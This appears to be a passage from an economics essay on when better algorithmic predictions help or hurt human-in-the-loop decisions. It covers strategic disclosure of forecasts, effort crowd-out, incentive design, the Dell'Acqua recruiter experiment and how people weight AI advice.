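ρ = (1 − q₀)h / [(1 − q₀)h + q₁(1 − h)].

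In the example this is 0.14/0.38 = 0.368, as before. For a human who is too eager to act, the relevant point is where a private "no" is just enough to stop them, and the formula becomes ρ = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₁)(1 − h)].

Proposition 8 gives the condition under which the principal should show the most informative prediction she can get. It uses a graph of her payoff at each forecast, assuming that she delegates only when it helps. Full information is optimal exactly when a convex curve, one that never bends downward, can pass through the points on this graph at ρ and at the two forecasts that the best available algorithm produces. Such a curve always exists if both forecasts are on the same side of ρ. If ρ lies between them, the curve exists exactly when the point at ρ is on or below the straight line joining the other two.

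When full information fails the test, the principal should weaken one of the two forecasts and leave the other at full strength:

- If the prior is above ρ, she keeps the high forecast and raises the low one to ρ.
- If the prior is below ρ, she keeps the low forecast and lowers the high one to ρ.
- If the prior is exactly ρ, she should reveal nothing.

Suppose the best available algorithm forecasts either 0.25 or 0.90, again with a prior of 50%. At 0.90 the principal acts by herself and is right 90% of the time. At 0.25 the human never acts, so accuracy is 75%. Weighted by how often each forecast occurs, system accuracy is 80.8%. The straight line between the principal's payoffs at 0.25 and 0.90 has a height of 77.7% at ρ. Her payoff at ρ is 80%, which is above the line, so full information isn't optimal.

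She can weaken the low forecast by mixing about 36% of the high-forecast cases, chosen at random, in with the low ones. That raises the share of "yes" cases in the low group from 25% to 36.8%, which is just enough for the human to use the private signal.

| | Best available algorithm | One-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.25 and 0.90 | 0.368 and 0.90 |
| High forecasts per 1,000 cases | 385 | 248 |
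| False negatives, as a share of "yes" cases | 31% | 55% |
| False positives, as a share of "no" cases | 8% | 5% |
| Stand-alone accuracy | 80.8% | 69.8% |
| System accuracy | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the principal hands the human 137 that she could have decided with 90% accuracy. The human decides them with 80% accuracy, which loses about 14 correct decisions. But the human also starts using the private signal in the 615 cases that had a low forecast all along, which raises accuracy there from 75% to 80% and gains about 31 correct decisions. The net improvement is 17 correct decisions, even though the algorithm on its own is 11 points worse.

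The design is one-sided because only a strong "no" does damage. This human is reluctant to act, so a strong "no" keeps them from speaking up, while a strong "yes" lets the principal act without them. The algorithm should therefore have few false positives, so that "yes" stays trustworthy, but it can tolerate many false negatives. The reverse holds for a human who is too eager to act. Xu applies this to developers, who may have to choose which kind of error to spend money reducing. If a developer improved the one-sided algorithm by catching slightly more of the "yes" cases, the low forecast would fall below ρ and system accuracy would drop from 82.5% to about 70%.

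Weakening a forecast doesn't always help the principal much. For the 70% algorithm in the first table, raising the low forecast to ρ only restores the 80% that she had with no algorithm. Its high forecast of 0.70 is too weak for her to act on without the human. The one-sided version in the second table does better because a forecast of 0.90 is more useful to her than the human's judgement.

### Very accurate algorithms

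If the principal could choose any algorithm, she would choose one that revealed the state, and would never delegate. When no such algorithm is available, Xu finds that full information is still safe if the best algorithm is too weak to override the private signal, or if its forecasts are close to 0 and 1. Algorithms with moderately confident forecasts cause the problem. In the first table, the loss disappears once the algorithm is right 80% of the time.

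Even when a system's average accuracy is high, a more accurate algorithm can lower the principal's payoff, because the effect depends on the forecast in each case. For example, an algorithm might be right 99% of the time in four-fifths of cases and 60% of the time in the rest, where its forecasts are 0.40 and 0.60. The principal decides the easy cases and delegates the hard ones to a human, and system accuracy is 95.2%. An upgrade then raises the algorithm's accuracy in the hard cases from 60% to 70%. Its stand-alone accuracy rises from 91.2% to 93.2%, but the human now ignores their private signal when the algorithm predicts "no". System accuracy falls to 94.2%, although the upgraded algorithm is still far better than none.

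### Hiding the prediction

Xu assumes that the human sees every prediction, and justifies this by pointing out that the human can't use a prediction in a case that the principal decides herself. This justification doesn't cover the cases she delegates, where Xu's argument depends heavily on the assumption.

Suppose the principal has the 70% algorithm, delegates every case and never shows the prediction. The human learns nothing from her silence, because she is silent about every case. Their estimate stays at 50%, so they follow their private signal and are right 80% of the time, which eliminates the five-point loss.

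The principal has to hide every prediction. If she hid only the "no" predictions, then whenever she showed nothing, the human would infer a "no", lower their estimate to 30% and never act, just as if they had seen the prediction. This principal has no reason to show any predictions, because the human would still follow their private signal after seeing a "yes" and would make a worse decision after seeing a "no".

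A prediction is harder to hide when the principal sometimes acts on it. Suppose the forecasts are 0.25 and 0.90, and she would like to decide the 0.90 cases herself and pass the rest to a human without revealing the forecast. If the human receives only 0.25 cases, they can infer the forecast from the fact that the case reached them. To keep the human's estimate at 0.368, she must also pass on 36% of the 0.90 cases, the same share as in the one-sided design, so withholding the forecast has the same effect as deliberately weakening the algorithm.

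### Whether the principal can keep her word

Passing those strong cases to the human goes against the principal's interest at the moment she does it, because she knows she would be right 90% of the time and the human only 80%. If the human suspects that she keeps all such cases for herself, the scheme fails.

The principal can lower overall accuracy by deciding cases herself, even when she gains only slightly on each one. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts are 0.35 and 0.81. At 0.81 the principal gains one percentage point by deciding the case herself, so she does. The human then knows that every case they receive has a forecast of 0.35, and never acts. System accuracy is 70%, when it could have been 80% if she had delegated every case without revealing the forecasts. Even a principal who can hide her predictions may therefore be better off with no algorithm, unless she can commit to a rule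 for using it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow rely on this kind of commitment as a key assumption, so the sender can't distort or conceal the result once she knows it. Kamenica (2019) discusses when that is realistic in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. A school that gives coarse grades can commit because its grading policy is public and applies to many students. A sender who deals with a long series of receivers may also keep her word to protect her reputation. An algorithm seems closer to the school than to the prosecutor, since the organisation fixes the software in advance and runs it on thousands of cases. But the organisation must also stop its own managers from looking at the stronger forecasts and acting on them.

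One way to do that is to never obtain the stronger forecasts. Kamenica describes a model in which the sender publicly chooses how much she will learn, then decides how much of it to disclose in a form the receiver can verify. This leads to the same outcomes as full commitment. For the principal, it would mean openly buying the weaker, one-sided algorithm. She could then act on every high forecast without undermining the low ones.

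Partial commitment may be worth much less than full commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and may be able to influence what it says. A small increase in the chance that she can influence it can cause a sudden drop in her payoff. The inability to commit can also lead to too much secrecy. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager whose sharing of information weakens a worker's incentives. If she can't commit, she conceals her information more often than she would if she could.

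### Whether she knows the human's cutoff

The one-sided design leaves the human exactly at their cutoff after a private "yes", and Xu assumes that they then do what the principal prefers. That assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but a real principal shouldn't aim for that point. If the human's cutoff is 0.72 and the principal thinks it is 0.70, a private "yes" no longer moves the human to act, and system accuracy is 69.8% instead of the 82.5% the principal expected. Showing the full prediction would still have given 80.8%.

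If the principal adds a margin of safety by raising the low forecast to 0.40, the design works for any cutoff up to about 0.727, and system accuracy is 82%. The margin lowers accuracy by half a percentage point but protects against a loss of more than ten points. How large it should be depends on how well she knows the human's cutoff, and an organisation that gives one algorithm to many people with different cutoffs will need a larger margin.

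### Whether the human would notice

In the model, the human knows about the weakening and has no reason to feel deceived, because the forecasts remain calibrated. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) make the same point in *Calibrated Coarsening* about a related method, designed for people with cognitive biases. It merges ranges of an AI system's signal into fewer categories, and they describe it as modifying signals "without deception".

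But honest forecasts don't guarantee the human's cooperation. A human with a cutoff of 0.7 counts a false alarm as 7 units of harm and a miss as 3. By that standard, the one-sided design raises the total harm from 731 to 1,005 units per 1,000 cases, because it leads to more false alarms. A human who understood this would have good reason to look for the original forecast, and reconstructing it from the case file would undo the design. A human who didn't understand it might notice only that the algorithm misses more than half of the "yes" cases and stop paying attention to it. Xu raises the second possibility and suggests experiments to test whether users can detect a strategic algorithm and stop trusting it.

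These difficulties are a good reason to check first whether full disclosure does any harm in the given setting. It may not. Under the best policy that Agarwal and colleagues estimated from experimental data, humans saw the full prediction in every case delegated to them.

### If the human only gives advice

The principal could try to avoid this problem by asking the human what they know and making the decision herself. This fails in the 70% example. After a "no" prediction, the human knows that the principal would act on a private "yes". The human doesn't want that, so they would report a "no" whatever they had seen.

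When the decision is a number, such as a budget or a factory's capacity, advice can be partly informative. Jain and Roy consider a company headquarters choosing the capacity for a new product line. A regional manager knows the local conditions, and a public study will provide some information about future demand. The manager always wants more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap grows when demand looks strong. Good news about demand therefore makes the manager's account of local conditions less credible. As Jain and Roy note, Chen had already shown in 2012 that more informative public news can hurt a decision-maker because her adviser then says less.

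How much the manager can credibly say depends on the expected conflict, which is the gap between the capacities the two sides want. If local conditions are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the manager can send two distinct messages only when the conflict is below 1/4, three when it is below 1/12, and four when it is below 1/24. With a conflict of 0.1, the manager can credibly report only whether conditions are above or below 0.3.

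A study can't reduce the conflict on average, but it can change how the conflict varies from one report to the next. Whether that helps depends on how the two sides communicate:

- If a neutral mediator handles the communication, the principal should reveal everything about demand.
- If headquarters can commit in advance to a rule for responding to the advice, it should reveal nothing unless the conflict might be large, and then use the study to identify when it is.
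- If the manager simply talks to headquarters, the best study is often a blurred one. In a numerical survey of the model, this was true for about four priors in ten.

In the last of these settings, the best study never leaves the manager about to lose a message, whereas Xu's design puts the human exactly at the threshold for using the private signal. In Xu's model, the principal's payoff jumps as soon as the human starts using that signal, so she wants to be just on the right side of the threshold. In the advice model, an additional message is worth almost nothing when it first becomes possible, and she does better by moving away from the threshold in both directions.

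Secrecy also works better with an adviser. If headquarters keeps the detailed demand data private and publishes only a coarse report, the manager's incentives depend on what is public, and headquarters can still use everything it knows when it chooses the capacity. The manager advises in every case, so being asked reveals nothing, whereas a human who receives only certain cases can draw conclusions from receiving one.

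### Restricting information and restricting choice

The principal in Xu's model can influence the outcome by limiting either what the human knows or what the human can decide. In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) prove that, under general conditions, these two problems are mathematically equivalent. Any problem of choosing which decisions to permit can be rewritten as one of choosing which information to reveal, with the roles of decisions and states swapped, and a solution to either solves the other.

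The two tools can still affect a given person differently. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an agent wants to match it. If the principal reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/3, the agent chooses 2/3 when it is above and 1/6 when it is below. If she instead reveals the exact state but permits only those two choices, the agent chooses 2/3 when the state is above 5/12 and 1/6 when it is below. So when the state is between 1/3 and 5/12, the agent chooses 2/3 under the first policy and 1/6 under the second.

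Lou (2021), in *Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation*, studies a principal who controls both which numbers an agent may choose and how much the agent learns, but never sees the information herself. Lou finds conditions under which, with the best combination of the two, the agent picks what the principal would pick given the same information and permitted choices. Xu's one-sided design has a similar effect. In the cases the principal delegates, the human acts after a private "yes" and holds back after a private "no", as the principal would.

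Lou also finds, in a standard version of the model, that a less biased agent should get both more information and more discretion. In *The Value of Information in Delegation*, Vairo finds that information and discretion are substitutes, and that the principal should allow less discretion in the states that she fully discloses. The results are compatible because Lou compares agents with different biases, while Vairo compares different states for the same agent.

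The principal might also be able to reduce the agent's bias, for example through training or supervision. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) models a principal who can pay to move an agent's cutoff after seeing the forecast. She should either leave the cutoff alone or move it just far enough to change the decision, because any further spending is wasted. With the 70% algorithm, a private "yes" after a "no" prediction raises the human's estimate to 63%, so lowering their cutoff from 70% to 63% in those cases would be enough to restore the lost five points. No change is needed after a "yes" prediction. Ozbek finds that such spending can make better information less valuable or more valuable. Finer information adds little if it is cheap enough to correct behaviour at almost any forecast, but correcting the bias makes information worth having if the agent would otherwise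 ignore or misuse it.

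## What a better prediction does to the human's effort and willingness to overrule

In Xu's model, the human gets private information about each case without effort. Most people have to work for such information, and a good prediction can lead them to put in less effort. A social worker may also get into more trouble for a mistake made by overruling the algorithm than for one made by following it. The human bears the effort and the blame, and the principal doesn't, so their incentives can differ even when both want the same decision in every case.

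### When checking stops being worth the trouble

Suppose the human can either accept the algorithm's prediction or check the case. The human earns 1 for every correct final decision. Checking takes effort that the human values at 0.1, corrects 60% of the algorithm's errors, and never overturns a correct prediction. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data.

If the algorithm is right with probability p, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.6(1 − p). This increase is at least 0.1 only if the algorithm is wrong at least one time in six, so the human checks as long as the algorithm's accuracy is at most 83.3%.

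| Algorithm's stand-alone accuracy | Does the human check? | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 88% |
| 80% | Yes | 92% |
| 83.3% | Yes, but only just | 93.3% |
| 85% | No | 85% |
| 90% | No | 90% |
| 95% | No | 95% |

System accuracy drops from 93.3% to 83.3% as soon as the human stops checking, and it doesn't recover until the algorithm is 93.3% accurate by itself. Upgrading the algorithm from 80% to 90% accuracy makes final decisions slightly worse.

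The human is better off after that upgrade. Before it, they were right 92% of the time and put 0.1 of effort into checking, for a net of 0.82. Now they make no effort and net 0.90. According to *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who choose their own effort are never worse off with access to AI, since they can ignore it. If a correct decision were worth no more to the principal than to the human, the principal would have little reason to object either, because the effort saved would outweigh the lost accuracy. Crowd-out is a problem when mistakes matter much more to the principal, or to the child, than to the person doing the checking.

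The effort of checking an algorithm's prediction therefore affects whether a more accurate algorithm improves the final decision, but it doesn't by itself make decisions with a human in the loop worse than automated ones. A human who stops checking just passes on the prediction, so the principal gets the same accuracy as she would by automating, though she still pays the human's salary.

### When the human can check a little

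The drop in the table happens because checking is all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* also describes a smoother version, in which a worker who spends effort s finds an error with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the worker is at finding errors. If we also assume that each unit of effort is the same burden, k, the worker keeps checking until the share of cases with an undetected error has fallen to k/α, whatever it was to begin with. If k/α is 5%, system accuracy is 95% whether the algorithm is right 80% or 90% of the time, so the better algorithm only saves the worker effort.

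Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove a more general result about a rational person who sees an AI's advice, chooses how much more to find out, and then acts. The effort of finding out depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a person who is already fairly sure needs less effort to become certain. When there are only two possible states, such as danger or no danger, advice never makes the final decision worse on average, whatever the stakes.

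For example, suppose investigating takes enough effort that the human stops once they are 90% sure one way or the other. If the algorithm's forecast is between 10% and 90%, they investigate until they reach that point and are right 90% of the time. If the forecast is 95%, they don't investigate, but they are already more than 90% sure. In both cases they are right at least 90% of the time.

Whether crowd-out harms a yes-or-no decision depends partly on whether people can gather information in small amounts. Chen and colleagues assume they can, which is roughly true of skimming a file for another minute, but visiting a family or ordering a biopsy is closer to all or nothing.

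With three states, advice can do harm even if checking is flexible. In the main example of Chen and colleagues, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment gains 3 if the disease is severe (10% of patients) and 1 if it is mild (30%), but loses 3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment dangerous (60%). Without AI, the doctor runs tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, before subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing. Suppose an AI identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. For everyone else, the possible gain from finding the mild cases is too small to justify testing, so the doctor neither tests nor treats. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, although the doctor is better off once the saved effort is counted.

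The AI in this example makes no mistakes about severe disease, but it does harm because the doctor stops running tests that also used to identify some of the mild cases. Chen and colleagues show that whenever such a harmful signal exists, there is also a series of increasingly informative signals along which decisions first get worse and then get better. Making the advice easier to interpret can also hurt, because the human is then more likely to rely on it and stop investigating.

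### Who should have the final say

If people work less when the algorithm is good, a principal might respond by giving them more authority or a worse algorithm. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when either makes sense.

In their model, an organisation has to choose a project. With probability E, an AI learns what each project is worth, which takes it no effort. A human learns this with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The human's favourite project gives the principal a fraction α of what her own favourite would, and the principal's favourite gives the human a fraction β of what the human's own favourite would. When the AI has authority, it picks the principal's favourite. Whichever of the two has authority uses its own choice if it knows the projects' values, and otherwise takes the other's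 suggestion. If neither knows the values, no project goes ahead and the payoff is zero.

The human works less as the AI improves, whether the human or the AI has authority, because the AI becomes more likely to find a project without the human's help. But the human works harder when they have authority, because what they learn then affects the decision even if the AI has also found a project.

Suppose effort e lowers the human's payoff by e²/2, and their favourite project is worth 1 to them. They then choose effort 1 − βE if they have authority and 1 − E if they don't. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the principal's payoffs, as a share of the most she could get, are as follows.

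| AI's success rate (E) | Human's effort if the human decides | Principal's payoff | Human's effort if the AI decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The human should have the final say if the AI succeeds less than about two-thirds of the time, and the AI should have it otherwise. But the principal is better off with no AI than with one that succeeds less than 75% of the time. Even if the human fully shared the principal's goals (α = 1), any imperfect AI would leave the principal worse off than none, because the human would find the right project every time without an AI to fall back on. That result is an extreme feature of this version of the model, and if the human's effort responds less to the AI, better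 AI always helps.

Athey and colleagues name the cases in which the principal prefers a worse AI. An "unreliable" AI has authority but succeeds less often than it could, which keeps the human working. With an "antagonistic" AI, the human has authority, but the AI's suggestions are biased in a way the human dislikes. The human must fall back on those suggestions if they learn nothing, so they work harder to learn something. This helps the principal only if the bias hurts the human sufficiently more than it hurts the principal.

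Both are odd ways to run an organisation, and they look attractive partly because the model doesn't include the more obvious remedy of paying people to check.

The model also covers only one decision, while people who stop checking may gradually lose the ability to check. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers whose skill depends on past effort. More AI assistance raises output at any given level of skill but reduces effort, so fewer workers reach the higher levels, and average output can fall in the long run. The paper cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use a new Python library. Those with AI assistance were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of what they had learned.

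Aouad and colleagues also find that a more capable AI can lower average output in the short run, even without any change in skill. In this case, the AI sometimes fails, and the worker must choose how hard to work before knowing whether it will. If the AI becomes more capable but fails just as often, the worker puts in less effort, which leaves less human work to rely on when the AI fails. Whether average output falls depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

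### Paying people to keep checking

In the illustration, the human checks the algorithm's prediction when the pay for a correct decision is at least 0.1/[0.6(1 − p)], where p is the algorithm's accuracy. This minimum pay rises from 0.83 at 80% accuracy to 1.67 at 90% and 16.7 at 99%, because the human must check more cases to find each error.

This can make checking too expensive for the principal even when it is worth the effort. At 99% accuracy, a check takes effort worth 0.1 to the human and raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, so it is worth doing if a correct decision is worth more than about 17. But the principal has to pay the human 16.7 in nearly every case, so she gains from the check only if a correct decision is worth more than about 2,800. If it is worth between 17 and 2,800, she would rather automate.

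Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, says a rational organisation may respond by delaying advanced AI, relying on it completely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. This can happen even when a human and an AI working together would produce the best outcome.

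The summary also recommends AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose, in the illustration, that all the errors of the 99% accurate algorithm fall in a recognisable 5% of cases, where it is right only 80% of the time. The human does not need to check the other 95%. Pay of 0.83 is enough to make checking the 5% worthwhile, compared with 16.7 when the errors could be anywhere.

Changing the bonus scheme won't solve the problem if it still rewards only accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that when pay is a fixed amount per correct answer, the expected payment needed to sustain human effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. They also show that under any payment rule based on which answers were right, including random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score, the required payment may grow more slowly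 but still rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

Their proof assumes that pay can't be negative. In the illustration, a fine of 16.7 for each mistake would motivate the human as much as a reward of 16.7 for each correct decision, and a human who checked everything would pay the fine in only 0.4% of cases. The threat would cost the principal very little. But few employees seem likely to agree to it, and fear of punishment has side effects, discussed below.

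Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, the principal already knows the answer and deliberately shows the human a wrong prediction. The human earns a bonus for getting these cases right and can't tell which they are, so they have a reason to check every case. In the illustration, if 5% of cases are planted, a bonus of 3.33 is enough. It costs an average of 0.1 per case however accurate the algorithm is, which is exactly enough to compensate the human for their effort. Planting errors keeps the human alert, which is the main benefit of Athey and colleagues' unreliable AI, without adding errors in real cases.

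The planted errors have to look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already caught. These look natural, but there may be too few of them when the algorithm is very good. The scheme was designed for jobs such as labelling data, where the principal can slip in an old case without anyone noticing. It would be harder to use with child-abuse reports, where a social worker might phone the family.

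Another option is to pay people to think independently where this is most useful. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem. If a correct answer is worth 1 and avoiding the effort of finding it is worth 0.1, a rational person will accept advice from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. In an experiment, 180 people classified 30 distorted images, either by accepting the AI's answer or by working out their own. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, while the bonus on every image encouraged people to chase the reward at the expense of accuracy.

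### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on how better AI can reduce human effort. The paper begins with a model in which checking always reveals the truth. The human makes no mistakes when the AI is useless, because they check everything, or when it is perfect, even though they check nothing. In between, the human sometimes trusts an AI that is wrong, so the accuracy of the final decisions first falls and then rises as the AI improves. Underrating the AI can only help accuracy in this model, because it leads to more checking.

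Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates who were good at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They reviewed four applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback after each, and then 32 without feedback. The results below are for those 32, after excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one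 plus the estimated effect of that AI.

| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the good AI followed it more often and spent much less time on each application than those with the bad AI, as the theory predicts. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference in time is better explained by the bad AI increasing effort than by the good AI reducing it. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked for more information, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

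The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the control variables). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the bad AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the more important comparison is with the AI alone. The good AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. The recruiters with the bad AI did about as well as that AI by itself. Collins argues that for a simple prediction task like this one, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to try to keep them attentive.

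Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways besides the accuracy figure. For example, the good AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did.

Saving effort can't explain why the recruiters did so much worse than the good AI. Someone trying to do that would have accepted every recommendation and been right 85% of the time. Instead, the recruiters overruled it in about 26 cases out of 100. Their accuracy was 74%, so about 18 of those 26 decisions must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and only about 8 a wrong answer with a right one. Recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it in 15% of cases, even though they had been told in their instructions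 that it was almost always correct. Underrating the AI didn't help people whose own judgement was right only 72% of the time.

### When overruling the algorithm is risky

Other people instead follow a recommendation they have good reason to reject. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. One of their examples is a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. The judge agrees with the principal about how bad each mistake is, except that the judge suffers an extra personal loss from a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. That loss could come from an audit or public criticism, or the judge might simply feel a mistake more keenly when the recommended choice would have avoided it.

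Suppose that wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing them each do 1 unit of harm, so the principal wants to jail a defendant whose chance of reoffending is above 1/2. If the algorithm recommends jail and the judge's extra loss is also 1, the judge loses 2 by releasing someone who reoffends, so the judge's cutoff falls to 1/3. This creates a disagreement interval, as in Xu's model, but here it comes from the recommendation, because the judge and the principal would have the same cutoff without one.

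To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that half of the defendants would reoffend and that the judge's own information is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the algorithm's errors are independent of the judge's and that the extra loss applies to overruling in either direction. If an algorithm that is right 70% of the time recommends jail and the judge's own information points to release, the chance of reoffending is 37%. The principal would want the defendant released, but the judge, with a cutoff of 33%, follows the algorithm and jails the defendant.

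| Algorithm's stand-alone accuracy | System accuracy with no extra loss | System accuracy with an extra loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The judge stops overruling the algorithm once the algorithm is right more than two-thirds of the time. When it is right between two-thirds and 80% of the time, final decisions are worse than they would be without it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every recommendation rule is worse than giving no recommendations.

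Like an aversion to effort, a fear of overruling affects whether a more accurate algorithm helps, but not whether a human in the loop makes decisions worse. The judge overrules too rarely, and only when surer than the principal would require. Overruling in those cases improves decisions on average, so the judge never does worse than an automatic rule that follows the same recommendations. A fear of overruling can't explain Dell'Acqua's recruiters either, since it would have made them follow the good AI more often.

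### When to withhold a recommendation

A principal who knows about this problem can change the cases in which the algorithm makes a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess find that if she must recommend either "jail" or "release" in every case, and the judge is afraid only of releasing someone against advice, she should generally recommend jail less often than she otherwise would. The best recommendation may therefore differ from the decision the algorithm should make if it acted alone.

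The algorithm's designer can often improve decisions by withholding recommendations in doubtful cases. Suppose the algorithm is right 95% of the time in half of the cases and 70% in the other half. A judge who always gets a recommendation follows it and is right 82.5% of the time. If the algorithm gives no recommendation in the harder half, the judge uses their own information there and is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, better than either the judge or the algorithm could achieve alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if withholding a recommendation carries no extra loss, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as the judge alone and the algorithm alone.

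The same idea works when the algorithm normally shows a risk score instead of an explicit recommendation, because a judge may still read a high score as advice to jail the defendant. In one example, hiding a narrow band of scores around the cutoff improves decisions, because the judge learns little from those scores about what to do, yet they still make one choice feel riskier than the other.

Withholding a recommendation helps only if the fear of overruling is strong enough to change what people do. In the 70% cases, a judge with an extra loss below about 0.71 would overrule the algorithm anyway, so hiding the recommendation would gain nothing. If people don't mind overruling, hiding a score takes away information they would have used well. Withholding may also fail if judges can infer the hidden prediction from the lack of a recommendation, as the human could in the earlier example, because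 they may be as reluctant to go against that prediction as against a stated one.

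## Humans who misjudge how much to trust each source

A human who shares the principal's goals and studies every case carefully can still make decisions worse by combining the evidence wrongly. They may overrule the algorithm when it is right, abandon their own correct judgement, or count the same evidence twice.

### The correct rule and a weighted version

The correct way to combine two sources is easiest to write in odds. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it turns up when the answer is "yes" than when it is "no". If the human's errors and the algorithm's are independent, then

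posterior odds = prior odds × human's likelihood ratio × algorithm's likelihood ratio.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83%. Two flags might therefore justify a risky treatment that one would not.

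The economist David Grether published a more flexible version of Bayes' rule in 1980. It raises each term to a power that measures how much weight a person gives it. With two sources, the rule becomes

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (human's likelihood ratio)^b × (algorithm's likelihood ratio)^c.

Someone who reasons perfectly gives everything a weight of 1. A human who is overconfident in their own information has b above 1, and one who neglects the algorithm has c below 1. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the evidence on when people update too much and when too little.

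Suppose a human is right 80% of the time, so their likelihood ratio is 4. Their prior is 50%, their errors are independent of the algorithm's, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they weight their own information correctly, they follow the algorithm in a disagreement only when its likelihood ratio, raised to the power c, is more than 4.

| Weight on the algorithm (c) | Accuracy at which the human starts to follow it | Where this does harm |
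|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | From 67% to 80%, decisions are worse than the human's own |
| 1 | 80% | Nowhere |
| 0.5 | 94% | From 80% to 94%, decisions are worse than the algorithm's |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | From 80% to 99.6%, decisions are worse than the algorithm's |

Too much trust can make an upgrade harmful. In the first row, system accuracy drops from 80% to 67% as soon as the human starts to defer, just as it did for the judge who was afraid to overrule. Too little trust never makes an upgrade harmful in this example, because system accuracy stays at 80% until the human starts to follow the algorithm. But too little trust can make decisions much less accurate than the algorithm would be alone. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, a human who gives it half the correct weight lowers accuracy by ten points.

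Overconfidence has the same effect here as neglect. Doubling b changes the same decisions as halving c, so a principal who sees only how often the human overrules the algorithm can't tell which mistake the human is making.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the doctor and the AI in the disease example both flag a patient because of the same shadow on the same scan. The second flag adds no information, so the probability of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor with correlation neglect would treat the flags as independent and estimate the probability at 83%.

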